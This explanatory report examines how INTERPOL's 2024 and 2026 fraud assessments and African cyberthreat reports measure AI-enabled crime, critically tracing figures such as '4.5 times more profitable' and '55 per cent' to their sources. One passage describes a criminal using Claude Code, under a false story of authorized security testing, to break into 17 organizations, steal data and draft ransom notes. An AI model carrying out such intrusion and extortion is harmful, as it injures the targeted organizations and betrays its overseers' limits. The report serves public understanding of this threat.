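# INTERPOL's assessments of AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime

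## How INTERPOL assesses crime, and its first global fraud report in 2024

INTERPOL, the International Criminal Police Organization, is an intergovernmental body through which police forces in different countries share information and ask each other for help. It has published two global assessments of financial fraud, in 2024 and 2026, as well as regional reports on cybercrime. It names artificial intelligence (AI) in these publications as a main driver of online crime. The reliability of that claim depends on what INTERPOL can observe directly and what it takes from others.

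INTERPOL has 196 member countries. Its General Secretariat, which has headquarters in Lyon and an innovation complex in Singapore, does the daily work under a Secretary General. Jürgen Stock held that post when the first fraud report came out, and Valdecy Urquiza held it at the time of the second. Each country also runs a National Central Bureau, which deals with Lyon and the other bureaus. National officials staff these bureaus, which are not part of INTERPOL, as the legal charity Fair Trials notes in *Information and Toolkits*. INTERPOL has no law enforcement agents of its own, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so national police make the arrests that press releases attribute to an "INTERPOL operation".

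### Notices and Diffusions

Much of INTERPOL's first-hand information comes from two kinds of message, Notices and Diffusions. INTERPOL's *About Notices* defines a Notice as an alert or request for cooperation that the General Secretariat issues, usually because a National Central Bureau has asked for it, and that police in every member country can consult. Its colour shows its purpose. Red Notices are used to locate and arrest wanted people, Blue Notices to gather information about someone's identity or movements, and Purple Notices to describe a criminal method or request information about one. A Diffusion serves the same purposes, but a national bureau sends it directly to the countries it chooses.

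A task force of lawyers, police officers and other specialists reviews these messages. It checks identity details and judicial data, and looks for political motives. INTERPOL's *Compliance and review* says that some messages reach other countries before the review ends, with a warning attached. Each country then decides what to do. The United States, for example, does not consider a Red Notice alone sufficient grounds for an arrest.

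INTERPOL also uses these messages for statistics. Its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) counts every valid Notice and Diffusion from 2024 and 2025 that carried the offence code for either banking and financial fraud or commercial fraud. This count measures police activity. Ten Notices may concern one gang, while a scheme with thousands of victims may produce none if police have not identified a suspect. A rise can mean more fraud, police who are more willing to send these messages, or both. Neither offence code shows whether the offender used AI.

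### What goes into an assessment

The other sources vary by report. For its first *Global Crime Trend Report*, in 2022, INTERPOL combined a member country survey with national crime statistics, Notices and Diffusions, academic research and information from the computer security industry, according to INTERPOL's *Our analysis reports*. INTERPOL used the survey to ask, among other things, which crimes police perceived as a "high" or "very high" threat. The answers are expert opinion, which is often the only evidence available where countries count crimes differently or hardly count them at all.

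For its 2026 fraud assessment, INTERPOL asked member countries how they expected fraud to develop over the next three to five years, on a scale from disappearing to increasing significantly. The countries also estimated how much harm it would do to the economy, society, health, governance and security, on a scale from none to severe. Analysts weighted the answers to derive a level of risk, so a "high" rating reflects what officials expect rather than a measured trend. INTERPOL ranks present threats differently, using police data to weigh criminals' capability, reach and impact.

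Companies also supply evidence, especially for the cybercrime reports. INTERPOL lists the security firm Fortinet and the payments company Mastercard among the contributors to its 2026 African assessment. Private partners and 18 member countries sent information for the 2026 report on Asia and the South Pacific, according to Digital Watch's *INTERPOL report warns of rising cybercrime across Asia-Pacific*. Companies can detect attacks that nobody reports to the police. But they mainly see attacks on their own customers and networks, and a security firm also sells protection against the threat it is describing. Both are reasons to ask how a firm got its numbers, though neither means the numbers are wrong.

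Britain pays for much of this work. In the 2026 fraud assessment, INTERPOL thanks the United Kingdom for its financial support. When INTERPOL released the 2025 African report, it said the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office supports the project behind that series. The Office also supports the sister project that produced the Asian report.

INTERPOL's *Joining dots and making links* describes its analytical reports as generally for law enforcement use only, though INTERPOL sometimes releases a summary or, as with the 2026 fraud assessment, a public report. The fraud assessment opens with a disclaimer that INTERPOL gives no warranty for the material, has not formally edited it, and does not necessarily share the views in it. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) has much the same wording about editing and views. This is legal language and shouldn't be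 given too much weight, since the Secretary General signed the foreword to the fraud assessment. Still, readers are left to check the figures themselves, and many of the figures on AI come from outside INTERPOL.

### The kinds of fraud

Neal Jetton, INTERPOL's cybercrime director, told the broadcaster CNA in June 2026 that AI "is not necessarily creating brand new crime types" but is increasing the scale and efficiency of existing ones (*AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol's cybercrime chief*, 2026). INTERPOL's categories fit that view. Its 2026 assessment kept the definitions of fraud agreed for the 2024 report so that the two would be comparable. The assessment covers deception for financial gain at the expense of people and private bodies, but not fraud against governments. The table lists the main types of fraud, along with sextortion and phishing, and one way AI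 can be used in each.

| Type | How it works | One way AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A fake message or website tricks someone into giving up passwords or card details | A language model writes a fluent email, free of the old telltale mistakes |
| Business email compromise (BEC) | Criminals pose as an executive or supplier by email so that staff send money to the wrong account | A clone of the chief executive's voice confirms the payment by phone |
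| Advance-payment fraud | The victim pays up front for goods, a job or a prize that never arrives | A language model writes the job offer |
| Impersonation fraud | The offender poses as an official, a service provider or a relative, and plays on fear | AI-made pictures show a relative as a kidnapper's captive |
| Identity fraud | The offender uses another person's data, or mixes real and invented data into a synthetic identity | A deepfake gets past an online identity check |
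| Investment fraud | The victim puts money into a fake venture, often through an app that the criminals control | An AI-made dashboard displays false profits |
| Romance fraud | The offender feigns love and then asks for money for an invented emergency | A chatbot keeps up the conversation |
| Romance baiting | A feigned romance or friendship leads to a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency | AI-made photographs give the suitor a face |
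| Sextortion | The blackmailer threatens to publish real or AI-made sexual images | A deepfake made from an ordinary photograph stands in for an image the victim never sent |

Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass for a real person. Fraud-as-a-service is the sale or rental of ready-made tools, such as fake bank websites, to people who could not build them. A scam centre is a site where many people commit online fraud together, some of them trafficking victims whom the operators hold by force.

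Most of these categories don't depend on the tool used. Police record a case of BEC as the same offence whether a person or a language model wrote the email, and often nobody could tell which. Ordinary case counts therefore can't show how much fraud involves AI. Finding out requires asking separately, and the answer will depend on how well police can recognize AI.

### The 2024 assessment

Stock launched the first *Global Financial Fraud Assessment* in London on 11 March 2024, at a summit organized by the British government. INTERPOL restricted the report to law enforcement but published a summary of its findings (INTERPOL, 2024).

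INTERPOL opened that account by stating that AI, large language models and cryptocurrencies, combined with phishing and ransomware sold as a service, had made fraud campaigns more sophisticated and professional. (Ransomware locks up a victim's files or systems until the victim pays.) INTERPOL added that criminals no longer needed advanced technical skills and that the cost was low. Stock, who spoke of an "epidemic" of fraud, said AI and cryptocurrencies would make things worse without urgent action. The other key findings and the regional summaries do not mention AI, and INTERPOL gave the public no case, survey result or number to support its opening statement.

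That statement also groups several causes together. Cryptocurrency helps criminals collect and move money, rented phishing kits save them from writing their own software, and language models improve their prose. All three may well have mattered in early 2024, but nobody could work out AI's share from that statement. INTERPOL itself listed an urgent need for better data collection and analysis among its findings. The lack of a figure shows that police were not yet counting AI-enabled fraud, or not publicly, but it is not evidence of what the tools could do then, let alone now.

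INTERPOL gave more detail in its findings on older methods and the people who use them. It named investment fraud, advance-payment fraud, romance fraud and business email compromise as the most common types worldwide, and found that offenders mostly work in networks, some tightly structured and others loose. It recommended partnerships between police and private companies to trace and recover stolen money. Its system for stopping payments across borders had helped countries intercept more than USD 500 million since 2022, most of it from fraud committed online.

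Fraud differed by region. In Africa, BEC remained among the most common frauds, while romance baiting aimed at victims elsewhere was spreading in the west and south of the continent. INTERPOL named Black Axe, Airlords and Supreme Eiye as West African groups that had long experience of online fraud and were growing across borders. In the Americas, it listed impersonation, romance, technical support, advance-payment and telecom frauds, and saw "emerging evidence" that large crime syndicates, among them Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital and Mexico's Jalisco cartel, had moved into fraud. Asia had seen a surge in calls from criminals posing as police or bank officers. In Europe, fraudsters chose their targets carefully and often combined several types of fraud in one scheme.

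Scam centres connected these regions. According to INTERPOL, romance baiting began in Asia in 2019 and spread during the COVID-19 pandemic as criminal organizations in the region's poorer countries adopted business-like structures. Call centres in Southeast Asia carried out most of the romance baiting that reached Europe. Traffickers staffed such centres by recruiting people through social media and messaging apps, then forcing them to defraud strangers. Operation Turquesa V, which INTERPOL coordinated in the Americas, found hundreds of victims who had been trafficked out of that region in this way. INTERPOL's original text used the term "pig butchering", which it replaced with "romance baiting" in December 2024 out of respect for the people defrauded.

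This part of the account is slightly at odds with the opening statement about AI. If language models had already taken over the work of courting victims by text message, gangs would have had less reason to traffic people to do it. Plausibly, people still did most of this work in early 2024. But gangs could have reason to use both, since a captive with a language model can write to more people, in languages he doesn't speak. INTERPOL's public account doesn't show which explanation is right. The emphasis had changed by the second edition, and Urquiza wrote in his foreword that it placed "particular focus" on AI.

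### The synthetic media report of June 2024

Three months after the London launch, INTERPOL published *Beyond Illusions* (2024), a background paper for police that covered criminal methods in more detail. INTERPOL's Innovation Centre presents it as an introduction to synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has wholly or partly made or altered.

Its clearest technical passage is about online identity checks. Banks must verify who their customers are, and many use a "liveness" test, in which the applicant blinks, smiles or turns his head in front of a camera. A real-time deepfake puts another person's features over the attacker's face but keeps the attacker's movements, so when he follows the instructions, the test registers a live person. The weakness is in the test's design, so the argument doesn't depend on a count of attacks.

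In the best-known case in the paper, criminals used deepfakes to impersonate a multinational company's chief financial officer and other senior staff in a video conference. An employee who had been suspicious at first made 15 transfers totaling USD 25.6 million. In another case, a woman heard what sounded like her grandson saying he was in jail and needed bail. She had already withdrawn the money when a bank manager stepped in. INTERPOL also described blackmail with deepfake sexual images, in which the criminal doesn't need to win the victim's trust first.

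Most of these examples came from the press. The video conference came from India's *Economic Times* and the grandson's voice from the *Washington Post*. The examples show that criminals had tried the methods and that at least one had paid extremely well, but not how common such crimes were. Some of the evidence is weaker. To illustrate synthetic identity documents, INTERPOL retold a *Daily Mail* story about a woman who lived and worked abroad for seven years on two fake passports, but its summary does not indicate that AI was used to make them. INTERPOL also repeated a forecast that 90 per cent of online content would be synthetic by 2025, citing a *Hollywood Reporter* article whose headline phrased the claim as a question.

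One item, a Purple Notice, did come from police channels. It had alerted member countries to criminals who used deepfakes in impersonation scams, sexual blackmail and investment fraud. The notice is a warning about a method and gives no count of cases, but it shows that INTERPOL's own alert system covered deepfake fraud by mid-2024. The Innovation Centre followed the paper with Project SynthWave, which brings together police and researchers from Southeast Asia to work on detecting synthetic media. The project began in March 2025, and the Japanese government is funding a further phase until February 2027, according to INTERPOL's *Project SynthWave PLUS*.

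## The 2026 global fraud report and the sources of its AI figures

INTERPOL published its second fraud assessment in March 2026, in full and with footnotes, so readers can trace its AI figures to their sources. The sources for the main figures support narrower claims than INTERPOL makes with them.

### What INTERPOL reports about criminals' use of AI

INTERPOL describes a trade in tools and services for fraud. Sellers on dark web marketplaces offer "synthetic identity kits" with AI-made video avatars, cloned voices and biometric data. Other criminal marketplaces sell phishing tools, fake trading platforms, money laundering services and chatbots that win victims' trust before anyone asks for money. Some of this trade crosses regions, with networks in Eastern Europe selling phishing kits to scam centres in Southeast Asia, which then use networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds.

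Member countries also report that AI is helping criminals commit more fraud with synthetic identities. Children's identities are useful for this because parents post their photographs and details online, and nobody may notice the theft until the child grows up. INTERPOL has also seen fake kidnappings increase over two years. In these schemes, criminals send people AI-made pictures or videos of a relative and demand a ransom.

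The police evidence is most direct for sextortion. Reports from every region mention AI-made images in recent cases, and North American countries report criminals who threaten boys aged 14 to 17 with deepfakes. Trafficking victims forced to work in scam centres have described scripts that begin with a fake investment and turn to sextortion if the target won't pay. INTERPOL thinks AI probably helps explain the surge in sextortion. This is plausible, since a blackmailer who can make an explicit image doesn't have to obtain a real one. But INTERPOL gives no count of sextortion cases, with or without AI.

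The report's most sweeping claim is that deepfakes and automated models have made traditional detection methods and prevention messages "largely ineffective". INTERPOL cites no source for this, but it does cite sources for four narrower claims.

### "4.5 times more profitable"

INTERPOL expects AI-enabled fraud to grow because, by one estimate, it is "4.5 times more profitable than non-enhanced fraud tactics". The estimate comes from a January 2026 study by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger of transfers, so an investigator who knows that a wallet belongs to a scammer can see whom the scammer pays. Burns Koven (2026) argued in US Senate testimony for Chainalysis that this transparency can expose the whole supply chain behind scams.

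Chainalysis looked for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. Scams linked to these purchases took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for those without such a link, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The ratio is 4.45, which rounds to the 4.5 in INTERPOL's text.

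Both figures are revenue, not profit, because the comparison doesn't subtract wages, advertising, software or the launderers' commission. If the AI-linked operation spent $2 million and the other spent $200,000, their profits would be $1.2 million and $519,000, a ratio of only 2.3. With other costs the ratio could exceed 4.5, especially if AI replaced a lot of paid labour.

The comparison also covers only cryptocurrency. Chainalysis estimated that crypto scams and fraud took a record $17 billion in 2025, a small part of any estimate of total fraud. Blockchain records don't show whether AI has the same effect on a fake invoice that a company pays by bank transfer.

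The comparison also leaves cause and effect unclear. Large criminal operations have more money to spend on AI tools and more reason to buy them, so they are more likely to be in the AI-linked group whether or not the tools help. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports, from the same study, that AI-linked operations made 35.1 transfers a day, about nine times the 3.89 made by the others. Unless the AI-linked operations ran for much shorter periods, they took in about half as much per transfer. Their higher transfer rate is consistent with AI letting gangs handle more victims, but also with big gangs being more likely to buy AI.

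The Next Web favors the first reading, describing "the same operation reaching more people", but Chainalysis compared different operations. A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they bought the tools, or compare gangs of similar size with and without them. The first reading is still plausible, because trained staff used to have to keep up each conversation for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many people a network could target at once.

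The 4.5 figure could overstate what AI adds, but it could also understate it. A scammer who uses a free chatbot, or pays for one by card, leaves no such trace on the ledger and is counted in the group "without" AI. If AI raises takings, these hidden users raise that group's average and make the effect look smaller.

### Agents that run fraud "from start to finish"

Agentic AI means systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with tools. INTERPOL states in its key findings that such systems can autonomously plan and execute fraud campaigns "from start to finish". Its only example comes from the *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

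The case was one of data extortion, in which a criminal used Claude Code, a programming agent, to break into organizations' networks, steal sensitive records and threaten to publish them. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent looked for weak points, collected passwords, helped choose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set a ransom and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. INTERPOL lists almost exactly these steps, including the "visually alarming" notes, as things AI agents can do in "entire fraud schemes".

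The human operator decided to extort money in this way, wrote standing instructions on methods and on which targets to put first, and included a false story about authorized security testing. Anthropic says the agent made tactical and strategic decisions within those instructions. Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, went further and told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He also described the change as one person doing what had taken a team, "with the assistance of agentic systems".

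"Start to finish" fairly describes how much of the work the agent did, but "autonomously plan" overstates its role, because a person set the aim and the approach. The crime also wasn't fraud as INTERPOL defines it, which is deceiving someone for money, because the victims knew they were dealing with criminals. This difference matters because success at breaking into a network is weak evidence that an agent could keep up a false romance for two months.

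The same Anthropic document has better evidence on fraud, which INTERPOL could have used. Anthropic found a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, generated images for fake profiles, and offered Claude as a "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies. Other criminals used Claude to build a service for synthetic identities, to run a shop that checked and resold stolen card details, and to profile potential victims from stolen browsing data. Together these operations cover most stages of a fraud, but they were separate businesses, each run by people. Anthropic learned of them partly from activity on its own systems, so this is first-hand evidence that criminals used AI in these ways. It can't show how common such use was, especially with other companies' models.

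AI agents have become much more capable since August 2025, so the extortion case is a poor guide to what a criminal could get an agent to do now. INTERPOL's claim may well be more accurate about the present than about what its source reported.

### The $442 billion

The largest number in the assessment is an estimate that fraud cost the world USD 442 billion "in 2025 alone". INTERPOL doesn't present this as the cost of AI fraud, but it is easy to read that way because the same key finding includes a forecast that fraud will escalate "mainly due to increased availability of AI technology and low barriers to entry". Others have come close to presenting it that way. PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026) mentions AI alongside the total in its headline and also gets the number wrong.

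The figure covers scams of every kind and comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit that brings together police, banks, internet platforms and others. For GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2025), produced with the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, the research agency Opinium surveyed 46,000 adults online in 42 markets. Respondents reported how much they had lost to scams in the past 12 months, including money they later got back. The list of scam types they were shown did not mention AI.

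The calculation multiplies the share of respondents who lost money by the adult population and the average loss. In the United States, 558 of 2,500 respondents, or 22 per cent, had lost money. Applied to 267 million adults, that share gives 59.6 million victims. At an average loss of $1,086.70 each, the total is $64.8 billion.

This method is sensitive to a few large answers. If one respondent in 2,500 mistakenly reports losing a million dollars, the estimate for the United States rises by over $100 billion. GASA therefore removed at least the top 2 per cent of reported amounts, and up to 5 per cent in some countries. This guards against extreme errors but also discards genuine large losses, which matter a great deal in investment fraud.

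The number also doesn't quite match INTERPOL's description. Interviewers collected the American answers in February and March 2025, so most of the 12 months they covered fell in 2024. The total covers only the 42 markets. Because the survey asked individuals about their own money, the total should also largely miss what companies lose to business email compromise, the type of fraud that members most often report to INTERPOL.

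GASA's earlier report, *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report* (2024), put losses far higher, at $1.03 trillion, based on 58,329 respondents. In Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%*, the telecoms risk specialist Eric Priezkalns mocked the silence about the drop and objected that Feedzai sells protection against these crimes. The conflict of interest is real, but he was wrong that GASA offered no explanation. GASA said in its methodology notes that earlier editions had extrapolated to the whole world, that the new one did not, and that readers should treat comparisons with caution. The drop therefore isn't evidence that fraud fell, and the series can't support INTERPOL's remark that the cost is "growing" either. For that, INTERPOL has to rely on national statistics such as the FBI's, which show reported American losses rising from nearly $4 billion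 in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024.

GASA has since changed its method again. Its *Measuring What Matters* (May 2026) explains that respondents now pick a range for their loss, then give an exact amount, and confirm it if it is high. Analysts discard contradictory answers and any loss above the household's annual income that the respondent cannot account for. The share of people who lost money fell from 23 per cent in the 2025 edition to 9 per cent in GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026), which covers 58,900 adults in 42 markets. In New Zealand, the estimated loss fell from NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million, while the share of adults who had encountered a scam rose only from 82 to 83 per cent. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) reports that the new estimate is based on 90 answers.

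Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), based on a survey of more than 5,100 adults, gives some support to GASA's American total of $64.8 billion. But Gallup found that 6 per cent of adults had been victims, against GASA's 22 per cent. That implies a loss of about $4,500 per victim, four times GASA's average. Because the surveys differ on both the victim rate and the average loss, the similarity of their totals may be partly luck. Losses in the tens of billions for the United States still look believable, but neither total shows what share involved AI.

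### Ten seconds of audio

INTERPOL writes that attackers can make a convincing clone of a person from "just 10 seconds of audio", for example from a social media post. It cites a January 2026 press release from Group-IB, a security company, and seems to rely on the same release for its claim about identity kits on the dark web.

A press release from a company that sells security is weak support for the claim that ten seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice, but anyone with voice-cloning software can test that claim on a short clip. INTERPOL also says the clone lets criminals get past authentication systems and impersonate people accurately. This is harder to establish because it depends on the system, the quality of the line and how well the listener knows the voice. The ten-second figure doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed or how many people have lost money to a cloned voice.

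### The rise in police messages and the risk ratings

Fraud-related Notices and Diffusions increased by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to INTERPOL's own data. European countries issued 38 per cent of these messages, and countries in Asia and the Pacific 28 per cent. INTERPOL says in the key findings that the increase illustrates police "collaborating more effectively", and in the chapter on the scale of fraud that it highlights "the global scale of the crisis". Both interpretations are consistent with the data, because they count police activity.

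The risk ratings look ahead three to five years and come from the member country survey.

| Region | Overall risk | What members expect | Rise in Notices and Diffusions, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | HIGH | Significant escalation | 54% |
| Africa | HIGH | Significant escalation | 60% |
| Europe | HIGH | Escalation | 69% |
| Americas and the Caribbean | MODERATE | Increase | 40% |
| Asia and the Pacific | MODERATE | Increase | 47% |
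| Middle East and North Africa | MODERATE | Stabilization | 17% |

Fraud is expected to level off only in the Middle East and North Africa. The rating for Asia and the Pacific is surprising because scam centres first took hold in Southeast Asia, and INTERPOL assesses fraud as a high-level threat there today. It is also odd that the global rating is HIGH when three of the five regions are rated MODERATE. INTERPOL weighted the answers but doesn't publish the weights.

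None of these ratings is for AI, and INTERPOL doesn't mention a survey question about causes, so the statement that AI will be a main reason for the escalation appears to be its analysts' judgement. That judgement is reasonable, but the survey doesn't independently support it.

### Large frauds with little technology

INTERPOL mentions no AI in several of the cases it describes in most detail. In one, a firm in Singapore received an email with a falsified sender in July 2024 from someone posing as a supplier, and wired USD 42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste. That is more than the USD 25.6 million that criminals obtained with the deepfake video conference described in INTERPOL's 2024 paper on synthetic media. Police used INTERPOL's stop-payment system to intercept USD 39 million, then arrested seven suspects and recovered another USD 2 million.

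In West and Central Africa, INTERPOL has found trafficking networks that pose as multi-level marketing companies, where members earn money by recruiting others. They mostly approach students and unemployed people aged 16 to 25, promising work, study abroad or a visa. Recruits pay a fee up front, and the network then forces them to bring in relatives and friends. The networks need only messaging apps, mobile money and face-to-face persuasion, and INTERPOL calls their method "low-tech" in contrast to the scam centres of Southeast Asia. A language model would add little here, because victims already trust the relative or friend who recruits them.

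Not all the attacks on biometric checks needed deepfakes. A South American group took over victims' phone numbers to intercept their security codes and had a technician forge fingerprints with laser equipment. In North America, criminals used stolen identities and forged employment records to buy cars on credit, then shipped them abroad before the lenders noticed.

These cases show that a criminal could still steal tens of millions of dollars with a believable email, so a rise in fraud isn't necessarily a rise in AI fraud. They don't show that AI matters little, because INTERPOL chose them as illustrations and investigators may not know how an email or a forged document was made.

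### What INTERPOL recommends on AI

INTERPOL asks countries to criminalize the malicious use of generative AI for impersonation, voice cloning and the related large-scale manipulation of victims. Someone who steals money with a cloned voice can usually be prosecuted for fraud already. A specific offence would matter more for people who make or sell clones for criminal use, if it covered them before any money is stolen. It would also let police record AI-enabled cases as a separate category, which ordinary fraud offences don't.

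INTERPOL's other recommendations are more practical. It wants investigators to learn to recognize deepfakes and other AI-generated material, and to know which clues help to attribute it. It wants countries to update the rules for how financial firms check customers' identities, and to collect fraud reports centrally so that analysts can spot patterns, including those of AI-enabled attacks. It also recommends public warnings with current examples, such as scams that use AI-generated voices. Older advice needs replacing. In the 2025 survey, GASA found that 27 per cent of adults still checked whether offers were genuine by looking for spelling and grammar mistakes.

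## The African cyberthreat reports and the claim that AI is in 55% of cases

In its 2026 fraud assessment, INTERPOL expected AI to increase fraud but didn't estimate how many cases already involved it. Five months later, it reported that AI was involved in 55 per cent of cybercrime cases in Africa and that losses had more than doubled. The 55 per cent is probably a share of countries, not of crimes, and the loss figures match the results of two police operations.

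### The regional reports

INTERPOL publishes separate cyberthreat assessments for Africa and for Asia and the South Pacific. The Asia and South Pacific series has editions for 2024 and 2026. The African series goes back at least to 2021, when INTERPOL attributed the continent's vulnerability to weak networks, wide use of mobile banking and a lack of cybersecurity policies. When INTERPOL released the 2025 African edition, it still described AI-driven fraud as an "emerging" danger. In the 2026 edition, it states that during 2025 AI became "the core operational driver of cybercrime in Africa".

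The 2026 report came out on 3 August and covers 2025. INTERPOL sent its member country survey to 49 African countries, and 36 replied. The response rate ranged from 94 per cent in West Africa to 56 per cent in East Africa. INTERPOL says it checked the answers against data from security companies to "eliminate reporting bias", but such a check cannot eliminate it. Security companies can confirm that phishing emails are common in a country, but they cannot confirm what share of police cases involve AI.

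Some of the survey results also change a lot from one year to the next. In 2025, INTERPOL reported that cybercrime made up more than 30 per cent of all reported crime in Western and Eastern Africa. In 2026, the regions above 30 per cent were Western and Southern Africa. INTERPOL comments on the increase in Southern Africa but not on why Eastern Africa is no longer listed. Cybercrime's share may have fallen there, or different countries may have answered the survey.

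### How criminals use AI, according to INTERPOL

For business email compromise, INTERPOL describes AI-written messages that copy an executive's tone, the company's jargon and the style of its email signatures. The criminals first find out who handles payroll or purchasing. They then break into an email account, through phishing or with stolen passwords, and send the finance department an urgent request to "correct" payment details. AI helps mainly with that last message, and the scheme worked before language models existed. INTERPOL cites no source for how often AI writes the emails. It also doesn't mention AI in its main example, an attempt to divert USD 7.9 million from a petroleum company in Senegal, which failed because the authorities froze the receiving account.

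There is better evidence that AI would help. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) reports that people click on 54 per cent of AI-enhanced phishing messages, 4.5 times the rate for traditional ones. (This is a different measure from the "4.5 times more profitable" in INTERPOL's fraud assessment.) Even a much smaller advantage would give a gang good reason to use a language model, since many are free.

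The security company TrendAI recorded some 600,000 sextortion detections. According to INTERPOL's report, most of the campaigns came through Phorpiex, a network of infected computers that sends mass emails threatening to release intimate material unless the recipient pays in cryptocurrency. The sender doesn't need to have an image, real or fake, so the detections show how much of this spam there is and almost nothing about deepfakes. INTERPOL's press release mentions the detections in the same sentence as AI-generated deepfakes, so a reader could easily mistake them for 600,000 deepfakes.

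Other evidence on sextortion does concern AI. INTERPOL reports that losses among Ghanaian victims aged 18 to 24 rose fivefold in 2025, largely because criminals made compromising images from photographs on social media. Its source is an article in the opinion section of a Ghanaian news site. INTERPOL also reports, citing the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, that criminals can now make a photorealistic explicit image from a single photograph.

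In identity fraud, criminals use AI-generated material to get synthetic identities past a bank's or phone company's checks. INTERPOL says they have opened bank accounts, taken out mobile loans and registered SIM cards this way, and that the worst-affected places shifted in 2025 to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where checks were weaker. SIM swapping is a much simpler method, in which a criminal persuades a phone company's customer service staff to move the victim's number to a new card and then receives the victim's security codes. In Kenya, SIM swap fraud rose by 327 per cent, and criminals took an estimated USD 3.8 million from mobile wallets. INTERPOL doesn't connect this rise to AI.

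The clearest AI case is from Uganda, where a deepfake video of a prominent public figure promoted a fraudulent investment scheme. Investors lost more than USD 2 million before the authorities intervened. INTERPOL also names two fake trading platforms, Optcoin and AfriQuantumX, that advertised with deepfake videos of national leaders and influencers. For the overall trend, it cites a sevenfold increase in deepfake incidents across Africa between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, reported by Smile ID, a company that sells identity checks. That period falls outside the year the report covers, and the increase may have started from a very small number.

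The AI material is weakest on ransomware. On one page INTERPOL presents PromptLock, misspelled "PrompLock", as an "emerging strain" that uses generative AI to write, adapt and run its own malicious code. Three pages later it says that PromptLock "remains a concept created in academia". A working concept is good evidence that AI-powered ransomware is possible, and criminals could build their own version, but it isn't a case of African cybercrime in 2025. The executive summary also refers to "AI-driven ransomware variants" from the criminal groups Qilin and Akira. The ransomware chapter doesn't explain what AI does in either group's attacks, though it describes automated tools that use machine learning to search for weak systems.

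### Where the 55 per cent comes from

According to INTERPOL, 55 per cent of cybercrime cases in 2025 "involved AI in some capacity, 47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". The wording is odd because "occasionally" and "frequently" can describe how often a country's police encounter AI, but not whether a single case involves it.

The chart under the sentence supports that reading. It shows how countries in each region answered a survey question with the options "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". Thirty-six countries took part, so INTERPOL's 47 per cent for "occasionally" would be 17 countries (47.2 per cent), and its 8 per cent for "frequently" would be 3 (8.3 per cent). Together, those 20 countries are 55.6 per cent of the total, which rounds to 56, so INTERPOL seems to have added the rounded numbers to get 55.

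The most natural conclusion is that 20 out of 36 countries see AI in cybercrime cases at least occasionally. This is an inference, since the report doesn't give the number of countries behind each answer, but INTERPOL treats another question in the same report this way. Asked about scam centres, 8 per cent of countries called them extremely present, 17 per cent very present, 33 per cent moderately present and 14 per cent slightly present. INTERPOL adds these up and correctly reports that 72 per cent of countries have scam centres. That figure doesn't measure the share of crime that scam centres commit.

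If the inference is right, the share of cases that involve AI is unknown. Police could fairly answer "occasionally" whether they find AI in one case out of fifty or one out of five. The survey also counts each country equally, however many cases it handles. The true share could be far below 55 per cent, but it could also be higher, because police often can't tell when a language model wrote an email. INTERPOL says its figure "represents a dramatic increase from previous years", but it gives no earlier figure.

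The wording became stronger as the number spread. INTERPOL's press release left out "occasionally" and "frequently" and said that AI "is enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". "Enabling" suggests that the crimes depended on AI, whereas the report used the weaker word "involved". OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, chose a slightly stronger verb for its headline, *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* described "AI-driven cybercrime" as a category that makes up 55 per cent of the total. The legal news service JURIST wrote in *INTERPOL report finds AI linked to over half of cybercrime in Africa* (2026) that AI "now drives over 55 percent" of cybercrime.

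The OECD's AI incident monitor also repeats the claim in an entry titled *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026). Its machine-written summary blames criminals' use of AI for the full $484 million in losses, though the OECD notes that entries don't represent its official views. The Decoder's *Interpol says AI has become the "core operational driver of cybercrime"* kept the milder word "involved" and reprinted INTERPOL's chart, so readers could see the survey answers. All these outlets treated the figure as a share of crimes, a mistake already present in INTERPOL's own text.

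### How well police can recognize AI

Many African police forces aren't equipped to tell whether a case involved AI, so even a survey that asked for the share of cases would have had trouble getting an accurate answer. INTERPOL reports that most frontline officers and investigators have had no training in recognizing AI-generated content. Only 22 per cent of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and 8 per cent of intelligence analysts have advanced AI expertise.

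These percentages may contain the same confusion as the 55 per cent. INTERPOL surveyed countries, not individual analysts, and 3 countries out of 36 would again give 8 per cent, while 8 out of 36 would give 22 per cent. So the survey may have found that three countries rate their analysts' AI expertise as advanced, which is little evidence of how many analysts have it. Expertise is scarce on either reading, and 92 per cent of agencies name a lack of it as the main obstacle to using AI themselves.

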